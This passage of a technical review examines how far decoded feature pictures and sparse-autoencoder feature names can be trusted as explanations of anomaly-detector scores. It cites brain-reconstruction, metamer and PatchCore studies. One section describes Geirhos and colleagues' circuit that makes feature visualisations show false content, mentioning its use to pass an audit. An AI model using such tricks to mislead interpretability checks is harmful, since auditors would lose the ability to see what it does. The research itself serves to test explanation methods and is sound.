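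In an invented example, an engineer initially gives a 50% probability to $V$, the claim that the vector carries a dark centre. When the vector does carry one, the decoder shows it in 90% of pictures. But the decoder learned from many flowers with dark centres, so it also draws one in 60% of pictures whose vectors carry none. Seeing a dark centre in the picture therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability of $V$ only from 50% to 60%. If the decoder added a dark centre in just 5% of pictures whose vectors carry none, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to about 95%. A test that measured only how often a decoder shows a dark centre that the vector carries could not distinguish these two decoders, because both would score 90%.

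*Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to generative AI in science. A model that has learned to produce realistic pictures will often produce a convincing one even when the claim it is meant to support is false, which raises the denominator of the ratio.

A picture can also be evidence against an interpretation. Suppose the decoder with the 60% rate sometimes returns a blank picture, and does so equally often whether or not the vector encodes a dark centre.

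| Decoded picture | If the vector carries a dark centre | If it does not | Probability of $V$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower with a dark centre | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Flower without one | 2% | 32% | 6% |
| Blank | 8% | 8% | 50% |

A clear flower without a dark centre is much stronger evidence than a flower with one, because this decoder readily adds dark centres. The blank picture is not evidence for either case, since its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that blanks are equally common in both.

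### Pictures from shuffled brain data

A decoder can supply content that the vector lacks and still look accurate in ordinary tests. Suppose an encoder for rocks records only silica and water, and the decoder has learned to estimate iron from silica. The decoder outputs 13% iron for a rock with 54% silica, which is right for most such rocks. If an unusual rock has 54% silica but only 8% iron, the decoder still outputs 13%, and the anomaly disappears from the reconstruction.

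The best-documented failures of this kind come from neuroscience, where researchers use brain scans to try to reconstruct what a person is looking at. One model, the translator, predicts a feature vector from the scan, and a generator turns that vector into a picture. The generator does the same job as the decoder in an anomaly explanation.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models to generate pictures from brain activity. Both had produced realistic pictures on the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of brain scans. The researchers then ran both methods on Deeprecon, whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals far less. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric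 shape, the methods produced a realistic but wrong picture. An older method, iCNN, which searches for a picture whose features match the predicted ones at several layers of a network, gave faithful results on both datasets.

In another experiment, they shuffled the values of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) across the test pictures, so the data no longer had any connection to what the person had seen. They then followed one of the two methods as published, generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the original. The results were still convincing. The other method did not include this selection step.

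If the invented decoder adds a dark centre 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent pictures has one is 23%. An engineer who keeps the best of five should therefore be about 82% sure of $V$ instead of 95%. For the decoder that adds a dark centre 60% of the time, the chance is 99%, and the selected picture is almost worthless as evidence. Someone explaining an alarm has the original picture and could easily make the same mistake by rerunning the decoder until the result looks sensible.

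Selection works best when there are few possible outputs. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the photographs in the Natural Scene Dataset fell into about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and that the same clusters appeared in the training and test sets. They compared each predicted vector with the vectors of all 8,859 training pictures and the correct test picture. For the CLIP features that the two methods relied on, the correct picture was almost never the closest match. When they removed a whole cluster from the training data, the translator often placed no test picture in the right cluster. They conclude that the methods largely classify the brain activity into a category from the training data, and the generator invents the rest.

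The mathematics behind this also applies to anomaly detection. If the translator is a linear regression, its prediction for any input is

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i m_i\,y_i,$$

a weighted sum of the feature vectors $y_i$ in its training set. However strange the brain activity, the prediction can't contain anything that is missing from all of them. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in DEMUD has the same restriction, but there it does no harm, because $\hat{x}$ is supposed to contain only familiar content and the residual keeps the rest. It would do harm if an engineer connected a detector's encoder to an off-the-shelf generator with a linear map trained only on normal parts. The map could remove the defect before the generator received the vector, and the picture would show an intact part. Simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues suggest a remedy.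 Once the training data contained enough different clusters, the regression could also predict new ones, and the number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Standard evaluations can miss the problem. Many studies check whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct original than to a randomly chosen other picture. If the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and a method always gets the category right but can't distinguish pictures within it, its expected accuracy is

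$$\frac{1}{k}\times 0.5+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\times 1.$$

A decoder that showed a typical bottle for every bottle and a typical zipper for every zipper would reach 75% with two categories and 96.7% with the 15 categories in MVTec-AD, without showing a single defect.

Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the true features of the test pictures instead of features decoded from brain activity. The two diffusion methods produced the right kind of scene, but their pictures did not look like the originals, while iCNN's came close. So the diffusion methods would have added details that weren't in the originals even with a perfect translator. Deep features can still contain visual detail. A search over pixels recovered pictures reasonably well from features up to about the 11th layer of a 19-layer network, and a search aided by a generator trained on photographs did so up to the 15th.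 The trained generator may have supplied some of the detail in the pictures recovered from those deeper layers. But a close match with one particular photograph is good evidence that the vector determined the result, because general knowledge of photographs would rarely produce such a match.

More recent work tries to separate content that comes from the brain signal from content that the generator adds. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) separately tests whether brain signals can rank the correct picture above unrelated ones and whether a generator can draw it. It also includes a control in which signals and pictures are wrongly paired. *Neurons++* (2026) warns that diffusion models can add plausible details when the brain signal is weak. It therefore alters, removes or amplifies parts of the signal and examines how the picture changes.

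*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reports that certain rotations of an encoder's features systematically shift the colours of the decoded picture. The decoder stays the same, so the change in colour must come from the features. This is strong evidence that the features encode colour, but it does not show whether colour affects an anomaly score.

If the decoder is random, decoding the same vector several times also helps. Many pictures have nearly the same vector, which is why *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) uses a generative model for each step back from deep features. If a flower has a dark centre in one run and a pale one in the next, the vector did not determine the centre's shade. Agreement between runs proves less, because a decoder that has learned that grass is green will colour it green every time, even if the vector doesn't encode the colour.

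### Blank pictures and unfamiliar vectors

Even a decoder that adds nothing of its own can fail on a vector unlike those in its training data. In DEMUD-VIS, some residuals decoded to blank pictures until Lee and Wagstaff shifted their values. Those residuals were large enough for the detector to select the original images, so they certainly contained something new. The blank pictures were due to the decoder's limits and were not evidence against any interpretation of the residuals.

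*Readout Representation* (2025) reports similar failures for a modern encoder. It inverts features with Deep Image Prior, a search that uses the structure of an untrained network to favour picture-like results. With CLIP features from any layer, the search was unstable and often returned a single uniform colour. An inspector who got a plain grey square for a flagged part could easily conclude that the detector had reacted to nothing. A blank might be more informative with DINOv2 features, but an engineer would first have to find out how often the same search produces one from them.

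The same study offers a way to test how far a method can be trusted. It moves a feature vector away from its original in steps, from a correlation distance of 0 (unchanged) to 0.99 (almost unrelated), and inverts it at each step. An engineer could do this with photographs of daisies with clearly visible dark centres and note the distance at which the centres disappear from the decoded pictures. If the residual of the flagged picture is farther than that from any vector of a real photograph, she can conclude very little from a missing dark centre.

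A user can tell from a blank picture that something went wrong, but a decoder may also turn an unsuitable vector into a natural-looking picture, as Dosovitskiy and Brox found when they decoded random vectors from layer fc6. To check a shifted residual from DEMUD-VIS, an engineer can decode a vector containing only the added constant. Anything that appears both in that picture and in the decoded residual may come from the shift.

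### Visible content that did not raise the score

Even if the dark centre did come from the vector, it may have contributed very little to the score, because how visible something is in a decoded picture has no fixed relation to its length in feature space. If the residual has a length of 10, its squared length is 100, and the dark centre might account for only 4 of that. The rest could be fine texture that the decoder blurs. The dark centre would then be the most striking thing in the picture, but removing it would lower the score only from 10 to √96, or about 9.8.

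The most extreme gap between picture and behaviour is artificial. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied feature visualisation, which searches for the picture that gives a unit of a network its highest value. They built a small circuit into an image classifier to mislead this search. The circuit works as follows:

1. A detector inside the network determines whether the input is a photograph or an artificial picture from such a search.
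2. For a photograph, the circuit's output copies a unit that responds to feathers.
3. For an artificial picture, the output copies a different unit, which responds to donuts.

A unit's visualisation can show a donut even though, on photographs, the unit ignores donuts and responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues created such mismatches using a detector that distinguishes photographs from the pictures generated during the visualisation search. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because the search starts from random noise and its pictures never look like photographs. When they gave every unit in the last layer a false visualisation, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations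 without changing its accuracy.

Few people would sabotage their own anomaly detector, though a supplier might do so to pass an audit. Geirhos and colleagues concede that such an attack may rarely be plausible, so they also looked for the problem in an unmodified network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, however, the activations from visualisations matched those from photographs of the same class only about as well as activations from photographs of unrelated things did. The match improved only in the last third.

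They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points give very little information about the rest of it. For a general neural network, knowing a unit's maximum and minimum values and which pictures produce them is not enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new picture's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds even if the function is known to be convex. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

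These results don't transfer directly to DEMUD-VIS. Inversion starts from the vector of a real picture instead of searching for an extreme value, and a trained decoder produces much more natural pictures than feature visualisation does. The formula for the score is also known, which removes some of the uncertainty in the theorem. But the encoder is still a complicated function, and one decoded picture doesn't show how the score would change if the flower had a pale centre. Finding that out requires changing the centre and computing the score again.

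### Pictures with the right vector that people cannot recognise

Even if a decoded picture has exactly the right vector, viewers may not see in it what the encoder registered. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used what they call model metamers, artificial pictures or sounds that give nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. They made each metamer by adjusting white noise until its activations matched those of the natural picture or sound.

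A metamer had to pass two tests to be accepted. By three measures, its activations had to match those of the original far better than the activations of two random training examples match each other. The network also had to classify the metamer and the original the same way. People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For all ten visual networks in the main experiments, people easily recognised metamers from early stages, but their recognition fell nearly to chance for metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these late-stage metamers about as well as the natural photographs. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result with spoken words, and so did visual networks trained without labels.

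If an anomaly detector uses one of these late stages, a metamer of a flagged part would get almost the same score as the part itself. The metamer would be a faithful explanation in the sense that it contains the information the encoder extracted, but nobody could identify a defect in it.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues describe a more misleading case. They changed the pixels of one photograph until its vector was nearly the same as that of a second photograph. In a standard network, the result usually still looked almost exactly like the first photograph, so a viewer would describe the first while the vector matched the second. Someone could probably use the same method to give a picture of a scratched part the vector of an intact one, with the scratch still visible.

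Engstrom and colleagues got very different results from networks that had undergone adversarial training. This training adds small changes to the training pictures that would fool the network, and the network learns to classify the changed pictures correctly. When they repeated the experiment with such a network, the result resembled the second photograph, whichever picture the search started from. This also worked for objects that were absent from the training pictures. When they limited the search to small changes in the pixels, it could no longer bring the vector close to its target, so pictures with similar vectors did have to look alike.

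Most importantly for explanations, Engstrom and colleagues did not need to favour natural-looking pictures. They warn that such a preference makes it hard to tell whether content comes from the network or from the preference. Two of the premises therefore conflict, because a decoder trained on photographs makes a picture easier to understand but also makes it more likely that some of the content did not come from the vector. An adversarially trained encoder reduces this conflict because its vectors can be turned into legible pictures with less information from other sources.

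It doesn't remove the conflict, though. Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, while Feather and colleagues had people identify the pictures. People recognised metamers of adversarially trained networks clearly more easily than those of standard networks, but still misidentified many from late stages. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Penalising rough pictures also made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did.

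The search method matters too. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a given photograph. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than metamers. So some of the pictures a network treats as equivalent are apparently easy to recognise, and a search from noise tends to miss them. However, Feather and colleagues found that recognition remained poor with every optimisation method they tried, and the new study describes its pictures as a different kind of object from metamers. The new study also tested recognition with networks instead of people, but this may matter less because Feather and colleagues found that recognition by other networks predicts human recognition well.

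An engineer who chose an adversarially trained encoder because its pictures are easier to read would also have to compute the scores with it and measure the detector's accuracy again, just as they would after changing the layer.

Viewers may also disagree about a clear picture. One person may say the decoded daisy has a dark centre, while another may notice the missing yellow or the lines in the petals. Studies have measured how well people interpret feature visualisations.

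### Checking a decoded picture

**Encode the picture again.** An engineer passes the decoded picture through the detector's encoder and compares the result with the vector she decoded. This is simple for the vector of a whole picture, but not for a residual, because the encoder always returns the vector of a whole picture. She can instead decode the original vector $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, encode both pictures again, and take the difference:

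$$d=\Phi(D(x))-\Phi(D(\hat{x})).$$

The visible difference between the two pictures corresponds to what the detector measured if $d$ has about the same direction and length as the residual $r$; otherwise, it shows something else.

She also needs to know how small a mismatch should be. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) compares two decoders by re-encoding their pictures, and it judges the mismatch against the distance from the target vector to the nearest existing image. The paper's own decoder came closer than that image in all but five cases.

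A large mismatch is a good reason to reject a picture, but a small one is not enough to accept it, because metamers that look like noise and Engstrom and colleagues' altered photographs also pass this check. A good match is also unsurprising if the decoder was built to match vectors in the same feature space. *Phantom Evidence* makes this objection to brain-reconstruction studies that optimise CLIP features and then use them to measure success, because this confirms only that the algorithm is consistent with itself.

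If two decoders both show a dark centre, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. With two independent weak decoders, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 2.25, and the probability of $V$ would rise from 60% with one decoder to 69%. But two decoders trained on the same photographs are not independent, so the true figure would be between the two. A better check combines different methods, such as a trained decoder and a pixel search that only weakly favours smooth pictures. When they disagree, the engineer still has to find out which one is wrong.

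**Decode random residuals of equal length.** This check estimates how often the decoder shows a dark centre without a reason. The engineer draws a vector $g$ of random numbers, removes its components along the directions the model knows, and scales it to the length of the real residual:

$$r_0=\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{(I-UU^{\mathsf T})\,g}{\lVert (I-UU^{\mathsf T})\,g\rVert}.$$

The vector $\hat{x}+r_0$ has exactly the same anomaly score as the original, but nothing in particular caused it. She decodes $r_0$ in the same way as the real residual, including any shift, and repeats this 200 times. If 120 of these pictures show a dark centre, a dark centre in the real residual's picture is weak evidence. If only 10 do, it is strong evidence, provided that the decoder reliably shows dark centres when the vector encodes them. She can estimate how reliably it does so from photographs of flowers with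 dark centres.

Random residuals can make a decoder look better than it is, because they may be so unlike real ones that the decoder produces only blurs, which will rarely show dark centres. The engineer should therefore also take residuals from other flagged pictures that have no dark centre, scale them to the same length, and decode them. Whoever counts the dark centres should not know which pictures are the controls.

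A **rescoring test** checks the reading directly, whereas the earlier checks concern the picture. The engineer edits the original photograph to make the daisy's centre yellow, then scores it again with the same model of normality. For DEMUD, this means the model from before the daisy was selected, because selecting the daisy makes its dark centre familiar. If the score falls from 10 to 6, the squared score falls from 100 to 36, so the edit has removed 64% of the squared score.

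The edit itself may affect the score, since a painted patch has its own edges and texture. To check for this, she can paint a patch of the same size elsewhere on the flower in the colour already there. If the score stays at about 10, the fall to 6 was probably due to the centre. She can also add a dark centre to a similar flower with a low score and see whether the score rises.

A decoded picture is still useful here because it suggests what to edit. With only 4,096 unnamed residuals, the engineer would hardly know where to start. But once rescoring the edited image has confirmed or refuted the interpretation of the picture, the decoder's quality matters little. If the score stays at 10 after she paints the centre yellow, the dark centre alone was not the reason for the score, even if every viewer sees a dark centre in the decoded residual.

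## Naming the parts of a score with sparse features and concepts

A rescoring test needs a candidate reason. A decoded picture can suggest one, such as the daisy's dark centre, but a person still has to put it into words. Researchers have also tried the more direct method of splitting a feature vector into a few parts and naming each one. An inspector would then get a short list of names, such as "scratch" and "glare", with a number next to each.

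*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2023), by Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, is an early example. It explains detectors through concepts, which are properties people can name, and judges a set of concepts by its completeness and separability. Completeness measures whether the concepts are enough to account for the detector's decisions. Separability measures how clearly familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ in those concepts. In the rock example, "water" separates wet rocks from normal ones perfectly, but if the detector also flags rocks with too much iron for their silica, a list containing only "water" is incomplete.

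More recent work mostly gets its parts from sparse autoencoders.

### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. According to Peng and colleagues, the idea is that a single picture usually involves only a few concepts, even though a large collection of pictures may involve very many.

De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, apply a simple version to the residuals of an anomaly detector. Write $r$ for a residual and $W$ for a matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. The autoencoder computes

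$$h = \mathrm{TopK}_k\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} r)\bigr), \qquad \hat{r} = W h.$$

The product $W^{\mathsf T} r$ projects the residual onto every direction in the dictionary. The ReLU replaces negative projections with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values. These values are the activations of the sparse features, and $\hat{r}$ is the residual rebuilt from them. Training adjusts $W$ to minimize the average of $\lVert r-\hat{r}\rVert^2$, without any information about which concepts to look for.

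Many sparse autoencoders use separate matrices for encoding and decoding and add learned offsets. Instead of fixing $k$, some add a penalty on the sum of the activations to the training loss.

The pentagon example from the discussion of superposition shows the effect of TopK. One feature alone produced a residual of length 5, whose projections onto the five directions were 5, 1.5, 1.5, −4.0 and −4.0. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 5, so the autoencoder identifies the right feature and rebuilds the residual exactly. With $k = 3$, TopK also keeps the two 1.5s, so the autoencoder reports two features that are absent and the rebuilt residual is 19% too long. The choice of $k$ can therefore make an explanation wrong.

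In this design, an activation has an exact relation to the distance that a detector measures. If feature $j$ is active, its activation $h_j$ is the projection of $r$ onto the direction $w_j$, so removing it gives

$$\lVert r - h_j w_j \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - h_j^2.$$

Suppose a patch is at a distance of 10 from its nearest normal patch, and a feature called "scratch" has an activation of 6. Removing the feature lowers the squared distance from 100 to 64, and the distance to 8. The reductions for several features don't simply add up, because their directions may overlap. De Santis and colleagues chose this design partly because removing one feature can never increase the distance. In a version with separate matrices, 3.34% of removals increased it.

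### How a vision-language model names the features

After training, the features are only numbered directions. Researchers usually leave the naming to a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and writes text. De Santis and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and named each feature as follows:

1. Collect the patches with the highest activation, with at most one from each photograph.
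2. Show the model each patch in its full photograph, marked with a red box, together with a close-up and a map of where the feature is active.
3. Add patches on which the feature has zero activation but whose embeddings are as similar as possible to the average of the first group.
4. Add a grid of nine normal photographs and, for some datasets, a description of what counts as normal.
5. Ask for a short name and one of three labels: anomaly, distractor or uncertain.

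The third step makes the name more specific. A feature for glare on metal cans activates only on patches that show a can, so a model that saw only those patches might well name it "metal can". Showing the model patches of cans without glare, which don't activate the feature, rules out that name.

The names read like an inspector's notes. They include "tangled protruding threads or fibers" for zippers and "bent or misaligned header pins" for circuit boards. A distractor is a feature that picks up something irrelevant to the inspection, such as "dark smudge or stain on the background fabric". Whether a feature counts as a distractor depends partly on the factory's requirements. For toothbrushes, the model treated "thin brown foreign filament or scratch on the dark background" as a distractor, although a factory with strict hygiene rules might need to detect stray filaments.

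Naming 64 features cost about three dollars. On average, the model labelled about 22 of them as anomalies and 41 as distractors, and it rarely chose "uncertain".

### Editing the parts of a PatchCore score

De Santis and colleagues used these labels to change the detector's scores, which also tests whether the labels are related to the scores. They used PatchCore as the detector and DINOv3 as the encoder. For each product category, they trained a separate autoencoder with 64 features and $k = 4$ on the differences between patches and their nearest normal patches.

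They then set all distractor features to zero and multiplied all anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, leaving unchanged the part of the residual that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. They added the edited residual back to the normal patch and passed the result to PatchCore, which searched its memory bank again and computed a new score.

De Santis and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pictures from a calibration set that was half normal and half anomalous. The median size of this set was 20 pictures for 40 categories from four benchmarks, and 150 for three categories from RobustAD, a benchmark that includes photographs with varied lighting, backgrounds and object poses.

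One experiment tested whether the language model's labels mattered by comparing three ways of choosing which features to suppress and which to amplify. The first followed the labels. The second used only calibration scores, so a feature counted as an anomaly feature if it was more active on defective calibration pictures than on normal ones. The third chose the same numbers of features at random.

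| How the features were chosen | AUROC, 40 categories | RobustAD, original conditions | RobustAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.8724 | 0.8745 | 0.6069 |
| At random | 0.8545 | 0.8906 | 0.6062 |
| Calibration scores | 0.8811 | 0.8910 | 0.5638 |
| Language model's labels | 0.8857 | 0.9056 | 0.6599 |

The labels gave the best result in every column. On the 40 categories, the gain of 1.3 points is small, but extra pictures alone do not explain it. When De Santis and colleagues added the normal calibration pictures to PatchCore's memory bank, the AUROC reached only 0.8751. A linear probe trained on the normal pictures and the calibration set did much worse, at 0.7872. The labels also helped under artificial changes of brightness, contrast, blur and noise, raising the AUROC from 0.8066 to 0.8210.

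On RobustAD under the original conditions, the random edits produced about half the gain that the labels did, so an improvement there is not by itself evidence that the labels are right. On the 40 categories, the random edits lowered the AUROC by 1.8 points, which makes the gain from the labels more convincing.

Under changed conditions, the labels did almost ten points better than the calibration scores. De Santis and colleagues take this as a sign that a feature's meaning adds information its calibration score lacks. This is plausible, because a feature may separate good boards from bad ones under one lamp for a reason that disappears under another, while "solder blob" remains a good description of a defect. But the comparison covered only three products, and most of the difference came from circuit boards. On those, AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.521 with the labels and fell to 0.289 with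 the calibration scores. The labels therefore took the detector from worse than guessing to slightly better, which would not be good enough for a factory.

Calibration scores are also noisy when there are few pictures. With ten normal and ten defective pictures, a feature unrelated to defects has about a one in six chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.63. About ten out of 64 such features would look useful.

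The labels helped on every benchmark except MVTec LOCO, which has logical anomalies such as a missing washer. There the AUROC fell from 0.8430 to 0.8419. This may be partly because such anomalies often leave no single patch unusual. But calibration scores raised the AUROC to 0.8570 with the same features, so some features must have been informative about these anomalies, and the language model seems to have misjudged them.

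The results also depended on the encoder and the detector. Across five categories, the joint edit added 2.9 points with DINOv3 and 1.8 points with another transformer, SwinV2, but subtracted 0.2 points with WideResNet, an older convolutional network. When De Santis and colleagues replaced PatchCore with a detector based on reconstruction error, the edit added 2.0 points on clean pictures and nothing on corrupted ones.

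### What the edits say about individual names

An AUROC for 40 categories is weak evidence that any one name is right. De Santis and colleagues therefore also suppressed and doubled each feature separately and rescored every test picture. On average, suppressing an anomaly feature lowered the scores of defective pictures more than those of normal ones, and doubling it had the opposite effect. Both differences were far larger than chance would produce. For distractor features, the effects on the two kinds of picture did not differ significantly.

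Suppressing a single feature sometimes changed the score substantially. In a photograph of piled bags with a defect, suppressing the feature named "upside-down (flipped) packet label" lowered the score by about 42%. In a normal photograph of a can, suppressing "localized glossy glare or specular highlight" lowered it by about 29%. These explanations name a property of the region as well as its position, which a heatmap does not.

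This rescoring test, done on the vector rather than the picture, confirms that the feature contributes to the score but leaves open whether "glare" is the right name for it. An engineer can test the name by removing the glare from the photograph, either by retouching it or by photographing the can again under softer light. The explanation passes only if both the feature's activation and the score fall. If the activation stays high, the name is wrong or at least too narrow. If the activation falls but the score hardly changes, the name may be right, but glare was not the main reason for the alarm.

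The choice of language model affected the labels more than the detection results. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on 81.1% and 69.5% of labels respectively, and the open models agreed with each other on 67.8%. Chance agreement would be about 53% if all three models used the labels as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Yet the edits improved detection on the ten categories tested, whichever model supplied the labels. Since quite different sets of labels produce similar gains, a better AUROC doesn't show that a given label is correct.

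De Santis and colleagues describe the feature names as hypotheses and note that nobody has a feature's true meaning to compare them with.

### How much of the score has a name

An explanation of an alarm should also state how much of the score its named parts account for, which is close to what Choi and colleagues meant by completeness. The 64 features account for less of the score than their names suggest.

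On test pictures, the cosine between the original residual and the rebuilt one was only about 0.5, so the direction of the rebuilt, named part carries about a quarter of the original residual's squared length. The other three quarters are unnamed. A gap like this is hard to avoid with so few features, because 64 directions can't span a space with more than a thousand dimensions.

De Santis and colleagues tested PatchCore on each part of the residual separately. Across the 40 categories, it reached an AUROC of 0.8368 with only the rebuilt residuals and 0.8697 with only the remainders, compared with 0.8724 for the full detector. The researchers warn that the two results can't be read as shares of the full detector's performance, because PatchCore searches for the nearest patch again each time. Even so, a detector can apparently find nearly all the same defects without the named part of the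 residual.

They also report that the rebuilt residuals recover 96% of the original AUROC. That figure includes the 0.5 that guessing would give. Above that baseline, the rebuilt residuals recover about 90%, and the remainder alone recovers about 99%.

A larger dictionary would not necessarily give a better explanation, though it might cover more. De Santis and colleagues tried nine combinations of dictionary size and $k$ on two categories, capsules and pills. The joint edit raised the AUROC from 0.859 to between 0.874 and 0.947, and neither more features nor a larger $k$ was consistently better. Each combination also produces its own set of features, so the reasons listed for the same alarm could change with the dictionary size and $k$, which have nothing to do with the part being inspected.

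Coverage, the share of the squared residual that the named features account for, is easy to compute for an individual alarm. An engineer could print it next to the feature names, because "bent pin" deserves much more trust as an explanation when it accounts for 70% of the score than when it accounts for 8%.

### Borrowing defects from other products

The calibration set is the main practical obstacle because it must contain anomalies, which are scarce. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method no longer relies on normal data alone.

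Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2026), in *SPG*, get around this by learning from defects in other products. They train a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on one set of industrial photographs in which people have outlined the defects. They learn two sets of non-negative coefficients, $z_N$ and $z_A$, and use the dictionary $D$ to turn them into a normal direction $g_N = D z_N$ and an anomaly direction $g_A = D z_A$. A patch of a new product gets a high score if its embedding $f$ is closer in angle to the anomaly direction than to the normal one.

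These scores are easy to take apart, because the anomaly direction is a sum of dictionary entries $d_a$:

$$\cos(f, g_A) = \sum_a z_{A,a}\,\frac{f^{\mathsf T} d_a}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g_A\rVert}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one entry. Nanaumi and colleagues looked at the patches that activated the most important entries and saw that some entries responded to cracks and missing parts in many products, while others responded to structures found mainly in one product. This suggests that only part of the vocabulary of defects carries over to new products.

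The detection results are consistent with this. When trained on the VisA dataset and tested on MVTec-AD, the method had an average image-level AUROC of 91.4%, with 100% on leather but only 66.5% on transistors. When trained on MVTec-AD and tested on VisA, it averaged 80.2%, lower than most of the competing methods. It was better at locating defects within an image, where it had the highest pixel-level AUROC on both datasets.

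Nanaumi and colleagues show a handful of the largest coefficients as the explanation, but the score depends on hundreds. The two directions together used 211 non-zero coefficients in one experiment and 644 in the other, and detection got steadily worse when the method was forced to use fewer.

### A dictionary learned from familiar pictures

Without examples of any defects, the dictionary has to come from normal data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this type called SAID, which detects images unlike the training data of an image classifier, in this case the thousand classes of ImageNet.

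They train one top-k autoencoder on each of several layers of the classifier, using only the familiar pictures. For every class $c$ and layer $l$, they store the average activations $\mu_{c,l}$. A new picture gets the activations $z_l$, and the classifier predicts a class $\hat{c}$ for it. The result is the average similarity over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l^{\mathsf T}\mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}.$$

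A low value means the picture is unfamiliar. In effect, the method checks whether a picture classified as a dog activates the features that pictures of dogs usually activate.

With a transformer as the classifier, SAID reached an average AUROC of 92.4% on eight datasets of unfamiliar objects, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven earlier methods. Its results ranged from 72.6% on SSB-Hard, a deliberately difficult set, to 98.6% on handwritten digits. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the lead shrank to 0.3 points, and one earlier method produced slightly fewer errors at a fixed threshold.

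Using several layers helped on every dataset. Some unfamiliar pictures, such as close-ups of textures or images with added noise or blur, were easier to detect from earlier layers than from the last one. The layer with the lowest similarity may therefore give a rough hint about whether the picture's surface or its subject is unusual.

To name each feature, Karmacharya and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the familiar pictures that activated it most. Unlike De Santis and colleagues, they did not include similar pictures that did not activate the feature. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether the names of the three most active features in each layer fitted each of 600 pictures: 200 familiar pictures, 200 of unfamiliar objects and 200 of familiar objects in altered form.

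The names fitted familiar pictures more often than either kind of unfamiliar picture, and the gap was larger in later layers. The judging was somewhat lenient, because the model was instructed to reject a name only if it clearly did not apply. The same model had also written the names. But both limitations apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so they probably don't explain the gap.

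The three most active features may not explain a low similarity. In an invented example, the average dog has activations of 0.8 for "fur", 0.6 for "floppy ears" and 0 for "stripes". A new picture, which is also classified as a dog, has 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. "Fur" is the picture's most active feature, but the picture shares it with the average dog. The similarity is low because the floppy ears are missing and the stripes are new. A faithful explanation of the score would have to list the features that differ most from the class average, including those that should have been active but were not.

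Another difficulty, shared with Nanaumi and colleagues' method, is that good scores needed many features, but a readable explanation shows only a few. The autoencoders for the transformer allowed 128 active features out of 2,048 in the earlier layers and 384 in the later ones. Detection improved as this limit was raised, up to about 450 features.

### Words for what was never in the training data

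Names that don't fit unfamiliar pictures suggest a more general limit of dictionaries learned from normal data, which contain the directions needed to describe that data. If an input contains something else, a poor fit can show that the input is unusual, but the dictionary may have no entry for the unusual part.

The wet rock shows two ways this can go wrong. Suppose a dictionary learned from normal rocks has a single entry, (0.6, 0.8, 0), which a geologist has named "iron and silica". The rock's difference from the average is (3, 4, 5), so the entry has an activation of 5 and the remainder is (0, 0, 5). The explanation would be "more iron and silica than average, and something else". The geologist can read this remainder as water, but a remainder in an embedding would have no name.

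In the second case, the dictionary produces a wrong explanation rather than none. Suppose it also has an entry (0, 0.8, 0.6), named "hydrated silica" because some normal rocks contain silica with water bound to it. This entry has an activation of 3 on the wet rock's residual, (0, 0, 5). The explanation therefore lists "hydrated silica", although the rock has exactly as much silica as the model expected. The remainder has a length of 4, so 64% of the squared residual is unexplained.

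A top-k autoencoder with a large dictionary is more likely to fail in the second way, because it fills its $k$ places with the closest entries, even if none is very close. Karmacharya and colleagues mention the fixed number of active features as a limitation of their method, but their reason is that some pictures need fewer concepts than others.

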